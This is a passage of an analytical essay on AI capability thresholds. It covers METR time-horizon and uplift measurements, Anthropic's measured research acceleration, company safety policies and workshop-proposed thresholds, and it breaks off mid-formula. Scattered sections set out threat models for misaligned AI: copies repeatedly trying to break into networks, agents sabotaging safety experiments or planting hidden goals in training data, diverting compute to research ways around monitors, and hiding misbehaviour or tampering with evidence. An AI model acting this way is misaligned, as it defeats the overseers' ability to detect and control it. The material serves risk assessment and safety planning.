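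METR therefore considered twenty hours too short to be dangerous, and the danger threshold could be anywhere above it. This judgement also assumed no sudden breakthrough and relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including one that the company had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities.

METR's tasks could barely have measured a 20-hour horizon. To find the limits of the test, METR imagined an agent that matched the best result by any real agent on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours if METR removed some possibly faulty tasks.

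### After the 20-hour mark

Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, close to METR's worst-case forecast for OpenAI in April, though Opus is an Anthropic model. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week is about twice the 20 hours that METR had judged too short, so the 2025 argument no longer covers the best models.

This doesn't mean that they have crossed the danger threshold. METR's review of Anthropic's July 2026 models, for example, found the catastrophic risks low.

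METR's tenfold mark applies to the speed of researchers, but Mowshowitz reports that its November finding at Anthropic was a doubling of overall progress. Redwood Research converts that doubling to a 5.3x speedup for labour, which would put the company roughly halfway to the mark. Cotra's uncertain guess is tenfold, which would meet it. AI with a horizon of around a week therefore either already has the first of METR's two worrying abilities or is some way short of it, depending on whose conversion is right.

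In its current guidance on loss of control, METR recommends studying whether a developer's AI is misaligned, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. The guidance doesn't include the length of tasks an AI can do. This is an improvement, because the first two subjects depend on motives and countermeasures, which no set of programming tasks can measure.

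The tenfold mark also shows how close usefulness and danger can be. It matches Greenblatt's 10x AI, which would be transformatively useful if it sped up safety research as much as other AI research. METR worries about such AI largely because of what it could help build. Even if a 10x AI couldn't take over, it might help produce a successor that could, leaving the safety team little time to use the 10x AI.

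### Horizons for an automated coder

Forecasters have mostly estimated the task time horizon that corresponds to the automated coder, a milestone that probably comes well after AI first becomes very useful. For comparison, the table includes Greenblatt's guesses from 2024 for lower capability levels.

| Source | What the AI can do | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Speed up research labour 3x | 4 hours |
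| Greenblatt, 2024 | Speed up research labour 10x | 2 days |
| METR, 2025 | Neither speed up researchers more than 10x nor replicate on its own | Up to 20 hours, at 50% success |
| Kokotajlo, until early 2026 | Replace a company's coders | 3 years, at 80% success |
| Kokotajlo, from April 2026 | Replace a company's coders | 1 year, at 80% success |
| Lifland, 2026 | Replace a company's coders | 125 years, at 80% success |

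Greenblatt thought a time horizon of about 16 hours (two working days) might be enough for a tenfold acceleration, but METR later thought it was not. Evidence from 2026 favours METR, since Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February and Greenblatt's best guess for the stronger Mythos Preview in April was an acceleration of only 1.55x.

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Kokotajlo cut his required time horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may be sensible, but the number is only loosely tied to evidence, because Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and nobody had watched an AI attempt a year-long task.

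The 80% horizon is usually about a fifth of the 50% one, so GPT-6 Astra's might be about eight hours. Kokotajlo's threshold of one year, or 2,000 working hours, would then be eight doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it in spring 2029. Lifland's threshold of 125 years would take seven more doublings and push the date to 2031. A 125-fold disagreement about the threshold can therefore change the date by only about two years. Both men expect automated coding sooner than these dates, mainly because they think AI will speed up its own progress.

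### Why a horizon makes a weak threshold

There may be no horizon at which AI can do all of a company's coding, as Lifland and colleagues concede. An AI could succeed at 80% of year-long projects and still fail at the few that everything else depends on. METR also doesn't count work as long if people could easily divide it up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. A 125-year task would have to be a single project that people couldn't split into independent pieces. It is hard to think of one, so Lifland's figure is only a measure of how far to extend a curve.

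METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and METR has found that AI does much worse when people judge the quality of its work as a whole than when a computer marks it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's for the same models. Naam infers from ECI scores that the best AI on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's own work.

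The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be only about eight hours using the rough ratio above, but that is still 40 times as long as 12 minutes.

Part of this gap may arise because METR times skilled people who are new to a project. An engineer who knows the project well might fix in 15 minutes something that takes a newcomer two hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests may be impossible. If nobody can do 15% of the tasks at a company, an AI needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. These points could shrink the gap considerably, but they are unlikely to remove it.

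Timing people on very long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. For tasks as long as Kokotajlo's threshold, time is a bigger problem than money. Timing someone on a year-long task takes a year, and at the current pace AI horizons would grow tenfold before the person finished. Cotra points out that METR already had to guess the human times for many of its longest tasks. Measuring a year-long horizon would rely almost entirely on such guesses.

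A success rate of 50% also means different things for useful work and for harm. If people can easily tell whether the AI has succeeded, 50% may be plenty, because they can discard the failures and try again. That rate is much less useful in alignment research, where they may not know which half of the results is wrong. Very high reliability is still a long way off. If GPT-6 Astra's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's did, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. This figure is rough because METR doesn't measure 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks.

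An AI that wants to cause harm might manage with a success rate far below 50% if it can try repeatedly. If 20 copies each had an independent 10% chance of breaking into a company's computers, the chance that at least one got in would be about 88%. The real chance would probably be lower, because attempts at the same task often succeed or fail together, as GPT-5's results show.

Other kinds of harm require much more reliability. A rogue AI that has to survive one serious challenge a week, with a 90% chance each time, has about a 6% chance of lasting six months. Monitoring can make break-ins require more reliability too. If the company shuts down every copy after the first failed attempt, the AI has to succeed on its first try, so it needs a much longer 50% horizon to be as dangerous as an AI that can keep trying.

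## Observations of how much AI already speeds up AI research

One way to judge how close AI is to the usefulness threshold is to measure how much more people get done with it. This is more direct than using benchmarks, which test AI on tasks that somebody else has chosen. Researchers have tried to measure the gain using randomised trials, staff surveys, counts of code and the rate at which one company's models improve. The estimates published in 2026 range from 1.04x to 12x, partly because they measure different things and partly because AI improved a great deal during the year.

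### Trials with developers

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed their tasks in advance. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown result is now out of date because AI coding tools have changed so much, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed.

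A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Those figures correspond to working about 1.2 times and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these numbers are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

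A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.6 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. The speedup is 1.24x across all ten tasks, but 1.04x if the developer leaves the tenth out of the trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving all participants the same task and letting them use AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

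This is the gain from one model to another, so the gain over having no AI should be larger. But the gain on research in general may be smaller, because a script's running time is easy to check.

### What staff say

Surveys of Anthropic's staff have produced much higher estimates than the trials. Staff reported a speed-up of 1.25x at first and 4x seven months later, in spring 2026, with Mythos Preview. The gain over working without AI therefore grew twelvefold, from 25% to 300%.

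Some samples were small, and the answers varied widely. In a survey of 16 people about Opus 4.6, answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.52x. The forum user wunan quotes figures from another Anthropic system card (a document published with a new model), in which the median among heavy users was 2x but the mean was above 3x, a gap that a few enthusiasts can produce.

METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the survey and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Greenblatt objected that nobody outside could tell what question had produced the 4x figure. He guessed that well-informed employees who had thought about it would put the acceleration of research labour closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

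People also tend to report speed when the survey is meant to measure value. In METR (2026)'s own survey, the median participant said AI made work 3 times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it increased the value of that work were between 1.4x and 2x. The two differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Kwa gives the example of a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. If building it takes an hour with AI and 20 hours without, the speed-up is 20x, but the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on it.

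If staff have always exaggerated to the same degree, the growth in their answers is still informative. For example, if each gain was really a third of what they reported, the gain would still have grown twelvefold. The growth is less informative if different people answered each time, or if staff exaggerated more as they handed more of their work to AI.

Kwa quotes Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card as saying that the 4x uplift left overall progress "well short of" a doubling, and that AI mostly helped with engineering rather than research judgement. The card estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that estimate, since Redwood Research's formula requires only about 5.3x for a doubling.

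### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far because it measures the improvement of the company's models rather than its staff's impressions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

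Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic justified its heavy redactions by saying the material could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. Lorica adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have ended the argument.

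The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval doesn't cover every reasonable way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep and be a reason to doubt the 1.9x. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case the rivals would be a poor guide to its progress and there would be reason to doubt the 1.4x instead.

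Including Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version was more cautious and put the speed-up below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private report's indicators. These small differences matter because a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

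All of these scores come from well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. As with other capability scales, a one-point gain near the top may not reflect the same gain in capability as one lower down.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

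METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI is responsible for about 0.72 of the 0.9 gain, which matches the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues calculated. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

METR is confident that growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change. It also found no shortage of computing power or data that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted that analysis. The interviews suggest that people still do essential work. Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

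Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than 50% of that acceleration. METR's finding about training doesn't rule this out, because Tadepalli's argument is about extra chips used for experiments.

Suppose AI speeds up research labour, and Anthropic increases computing power for experiments by the same factor beyond its usual growth. Under Redwood Research's formula, that factor needs to be only 2.35 to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. With the faster labour alone, progress would be 1.4 times as fast, so AI labour would account for about 44% of the gain.

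If chips rather than AI supply half of the acceleration, a government could slow it by restricting computing power for research, as Tadepalli points out. One could still attribute the whole gain to AI, since the company bought the chips because AI had made them more useful.

### One period, several speed-ups

Accurate estimates of coding uplift, research labour acceleration and overall progress speed-up can differ several-fold, because each measure covers more of the research process than the one before, including parts that AI speeds up less.

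Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The same work now takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher is 1.78 times as fast overall. The true gain is somewhat larger, because researchers can switch to projects that need more code.

Kwa uses the eightfold increase in code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much AI speeds up research labour. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, the speedup is the square root of eight, or 2.83x. This estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, and it stays close to 2.8x whether coding itself is 4 or 23 times as fast.

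It depends more on whether AI writes longer code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code for a task when they could use AI. The second column of figures below uses Kwa's middle value of 1.83. The last two rows apply Redwood Research's formula and assume computing power stays on trend.

| Quantity | All code counts fully | AI's code is 1.83 times as long |
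|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8x | 4.4x |
| Research labour acceleration | 2.8x | 2.1x |
| Speed of AI research | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| Overall progress speed-up | 1.5x | 1.3x |

Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of it at the start of that period. But some of the extra code may be barely useful. Kwa's central estimate for labour is about 2.5 times.

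METR's result can also be converted from overall progress back to labour. If AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, Redwood Research's formula implies that it accelerates research labour by about 3.8x. Cotra starts from a full doubling of progress and arrives at about 10x in three steps. First, larger training runs supply part of all progress, so for progress to double, the research that makes AI more efficient must go about two to three times as fast. Second, labour is only one input to that research, and if experiments matter equally, the acceleration of labour is the square of this number, or 4x to 9x. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour.

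The last step explains much of the difference between 3.8x and 10x, because Redwood Research's formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cotra notes that 10x is close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic staff now report informally, but this is weak support for 10x given the record of such reports.

### Greenblatt's estimates and the November result

Greenblatt raised his estimates gradually during 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he put the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of the year, and he raised it to 1.75x for Mythos Preview. His estimate for all research labour rose from 1.55x in April to 1.7x by August.

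According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt said after METR's report that he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. This fits his estimate of 1.7x for labour, which gives about 1.23x overall on Redwood Research's formula. METR's central figure for AI's contribution is well above his range. At the bottom of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the gain, his August estimate would have been almost exactly right.

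In April he had also said that if he came to believe AI was really making Anthropic's staff four times as fast, his median estimate of the time until AI research parity would fall from five years to about two and a half. The 3.8x implied by METR's central figures is very close to fourfold, though the figure is nearer 2.35x if Tadepalli is right about computing power.

### Whether safety research speeds up as well

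Nearly all of this evidence comes from software engineering and AI capabilities research. AI above the usefulness threshold has to help handle later systems, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. Safety progress is also harder to measure, and the paper points out that an AI hiding its misbehaviour would make it harder still.

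A modest speed-up could leave safety researchers worse off. Suppose AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast but makes a safety team only 1.5 times as fast. The team gets more done each year, but about 12% less between one level of AI capability and the next than it would without AI. To get more done between levels, it would have to work more than 1.7 times as fast.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare safety and capabilities research directly. The easiest way is to ask both groups of staff the same survey questions, though their answers would have the usual problems of self-reports. A randomised trial like METR's pilot would be better, but researchers would have to find a safety task whose results they can score as reliably as a script's running time.

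These speed-ups don't show whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because an AI could make engineers much faster without being able to escape the company's control or survive outside it.

The speed-up can still weaken the countermeasures that help set the danger threshold. AI produces more code and experiments for people to review, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to record attempts by AI to subvert the research process, and to recheck past reviews for errors that people missed. Such errors can build up unnoticed even while benchmark scores keep rising at 1.9 times the old rate.

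## Thresholds set by AI companies and proposed to governments

The safety policies of the largest AI companies name capability levels at which the companies will add safeguards. Some of these levels concern AI research and use the same quantities as the estimates above, such as how much AI speeds up progress. But a company sets a *trigger* at the point where it wants to start acting, which should be some way below the point where catastrophe becomes possible. Readers therefore can't work out from the trigger alone where catastrophe becomes possible.

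Anthropic's first policy quantified this margin, calling for a sixfold buffer in training scale between the models the company tested and models with a dangerous ability. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. It explains in the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026) that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence and that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish one.

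### What each company measures

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a threshold for automated research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security. The policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. AI would meet the threshold if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

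The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate. The earlier rate is the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. The new rate must also be double what the company would otherwise expect. It must be plausible that automated research, as opposed to more staff or chips, is a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

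Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithms each used to improve threefold a year, their combined gain was ninefold a year. At twice the pace, the yearly gain would be 81-fold ($9 \times 9$) rather than 18-fold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for self-improvement, both measured against 2024. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The early sign would be an agent better than any human research scientist. The later sign would be a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months.

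The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also separates acceleration from automation. It matches them to security levels 3 and 4, as defined by the research organisation RAND. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing a model, and level 4 should stop most attempts by the most capable states.

| Threshold | Unit | Reference period | Safeguard |
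|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Pace of overall AI progress (2x), or cost of replacing all research staff | Before AI contributed much to research | Stronger security, logging of AI development, alignment assessments, outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Value of an assistant for each researcher | 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time per generation of models (one-fifth), or a superhuman research agent | 2024 | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
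| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress (for example, 2x) | 2020–2024 | RAND security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Cost of replacing any Google team that improves AI capabilities | None | RAND security level 4 |

These thresholds are far apart when converted to research labour acceleration. Under Redwood Research's formula, if computing power stays on trend, doubling the pace of overall progress, which is Anthropic's trigger, takes a labour acceleration of about 5.3x. Making progress five times as fast, as OpenAI's Critical level requires, takes about 34x. Anthropic's trigger would therefore fall between Greenblatt's 3x and 10x AIs, where he put the unmitigated risk of takeover between 0.25% and 5%. OpenAI's Critical level is close to full automation, where he put the risk at 25%.

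OpenAI's High level is much lower. It is equivalent to giving each researcher an assistant, which roughly doubles the number of staff. Under the AI Futures Model's rule for coders, a hundred times as many people increase speed tenfold, so doubling the staff increases it only about 1.4x. Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic's best model in April 2026 was already slightly above that.

Two of the companies also have thresholds that are more like the danger threshold. Anthropic has one for AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly use sabotage to irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Such an AI needs only "moderate" capacity for acting on its own and for subterfuge, so the same model could be over the threshold inside an AI company and under it in an ordinary office. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold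 for a model that is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that without additional safeguards the company can't rule out that it would undermine human control. A model reaches a higher level if the company can't rule this out even when automated monitors are reading the model's reasoning. Neither company gives a number, but both take account of access or countermeasures, which a measure of research speed leaves out.

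### The dangerous ability is also the goal

The companies are working towards the abilities their policies treat as dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. An AI that met the second target could also meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level at which its 2025 framework calls for halting development until safeguards are specified.

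Anthropic's plans have the same tension. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the stage at which AI agents can build and train new models "closing the loop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing for its stock market listing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

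This ability could also be used to make AI safer. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked alone on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to do better on public benchmarks. For all ten, it found fixes that raised the target scores without making the models less capable. This is early evidence that AI can do some empirical safety research by itself, but the benchmarks gave Claude a clear score to improve. Anthropic says that measuring the success of alignment research in general remains enormously challenging.

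The policies set no thresholds for usefulness, so they don't require a company to move AI labour into safety research once its AI becomes good enough to help. The company could use the same measurements to detect when that happens.

### How Anthropic has moved its triggers

Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times, in both directions. Its first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level of this ability it had originally chosen didn't require those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests.

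In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling out that it had was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy without that threshold.

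The timing could suggest that Anthropic removed a threshold because its models were about to cross it. But the company had already promised sabotage risk reports for stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Its current policy says it may be sensible to reintroduce earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

The rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It therefore separates measures it expects to take whatever its rivals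 do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry.

For automated research, Anthropic's own measures include ambitious security projects and central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AIs. The industry-wide standard is much stricter. A developer would need a strong argument that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. It would also have to show that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI had tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone.

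Anthropic does promise to delay development in some circumstances. For example, it will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model over the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. That condition is hard to meet when an OpenAI model scores about as well as Anthropic's best. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, until Anthropic matches their precautions.

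The definition of dramatic acceleration has changed twice more since the rewrite. In February it referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress itself, which is harder to double.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count its threshold as met if AI only offset a slowdown. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools doubled it again, progress would be twice as fast as it would be without those tools, but no faster than before the shortage. AI that helpful could be well above the usefulness threshold without meeting Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate, and admits that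 this has been difficult to define.

### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

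The next report, in August, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including one called Model 2 that the company has no plans to release (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). It raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software.

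Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from misalignment separately. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting everything they do is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. This assessment considers ability, motive and countermeasures, while the threshold for automated research depends mainly on the pace of progress.

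METR could therefore agree, in its November review, that the July models posed low catastrophic risk and still find it plausible that they had crossed this early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR thought the public report would have been more informative if it had given the speed-up as roughly twofold rather than less than twofold.

In early November, Anthropic's stock market filing said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

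Anthropic's policy allows this, because the company needs only to "observe or expect" a doubling. METR's central measurement was 1.9x with a wide margin of error, so whether a doubling had already happened was a close call. METR's comparison period also included some AI help, which would make the acceleration look smaller than against a period without any. The policy requires only that AI is *plausibly* a substantial cause. AI could meet that requirement even if Tadepalli is right that extra chips explain more than half of the gain, because its share could still be over 40%.

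The practical consequences are less clear because Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expects of future models. Under its policy, a model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and the public version leaves out information that safety researchers would need, the report must go through a full outside review. Since the November statement was about future models, Anthropic could still maintain that no existing model is highly capable. The policy requires a new risk report within six months of the last one, which means by mid-February 2027, and that report should have to address the question.

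Outside review matters more as companies withhold stronger models from the public. METR could not publish most of its key evidence about Anthropic, and Brinsa notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR could therefore check Anthropic's account of its progress but could not directly test the capabilities of its newest AI.

OpenAI has declared a different threshold met, rating GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported test results that support the rating. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a Critical rating does not by itself prevent a model's release. The rating covers hacking ability, which is relevant to loss of control because a misaligned AI that can break into well-defended networks has more ways to escape and do harm.

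### Two thresholds from an international workshop

Company policies bind only the companies that write them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) proposes thresholds for every leading developer, with a role for governments. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking, and its contributors work at American, Chinese, Canadian and other institutions.

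The first threshold is the point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A company has reached it when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. By then, the company should thoroughly understand how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect AI agents using large amounts of computing power for unauthorised purposes. The main worry is sabotage by agents, which might falsify safety experiments, plant hidden goals in training data, or use chips meant for ordinary experiments to research ways around their monitors.

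Clymer and colleagues suggest three indicators that a developer is getting close: how much code AI agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take human researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff say the agents are. All three have increased substantially since 2025. The trend at the time suggested that agents would complete week-long software tasks by early 2027, and METR reported time horizons of about that length in November 2026.

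This is a weaker requirement than its name suggests. People working in parallel get in each other's way, so losing half the staff would reduce a company's output by less than half. By the earlier rule for coders, the remaining half would still do about 71% of the work, so a labour acceleration of 1.4x would be enough, rather than the 2x needed if research divided perfectly among staff. A company that laid off its weakest half would lose even less. Greenblatt's August estimate for Anthropic was 1.7x, and METR's results imply about 3.8x, so Anthropic has quite possibly crossed this threshold already. The threshold has the same form as Cotra's parity, but she compares losing the AI with losing *all* the humans, which makes parity much harder to reach.

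The second threshold is closer to danger. AI agents cross it if they could rapidly improve themselves or other AIs until those systems were capable of catastrophe, with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues roughly quantify each part of this definition.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Rapidly | For example, within one year |
| Catastrophic capabilities | Enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people |
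| Little computing power | Less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time |
| Little human help | No more than a handful of people with generic technical skills |

The improvement could come from AI rewriting its own algorithms, or from AI generating training data, learning from it and then generating better data. Clymer and colleagues call both routes speculative, and say AI may never cross the threshold if software changes alone can't improve it with few resources. AI could also cross the threshold at a different time from when it automates research.

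By this point, a developer should quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British government institutes tested models only before outside release, so a sudden advance inside a company could have surprised them. The developer should also have security strong enough to stop its own AI and well-funded attackers from copying its software. A stolen model that looks harmless at first might become extremely dangerous after months of improving itself.

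Even this threshold isn't quite the danger threshold, because the agents that cross it may be unable to cause a catastrophe themselves. They only need to be able to produce, within about a year, something that could. This resembles Rogero's requirement that a safe AI researcher must be unable to design a successor that could defeat humanity. The definition also leaves out whether monitors would catch the improvement and whether guards control the chips.

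Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds are deadlines for having safeguards ready, and most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare. A company that started when the proposal appeared in 2025 would finish in 2027 at the earliest, which would be too late if the first threshold were reached in 2026.

### A limit measured by perplexity

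A more recent proposal would replace separate company triggers with shared limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

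Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

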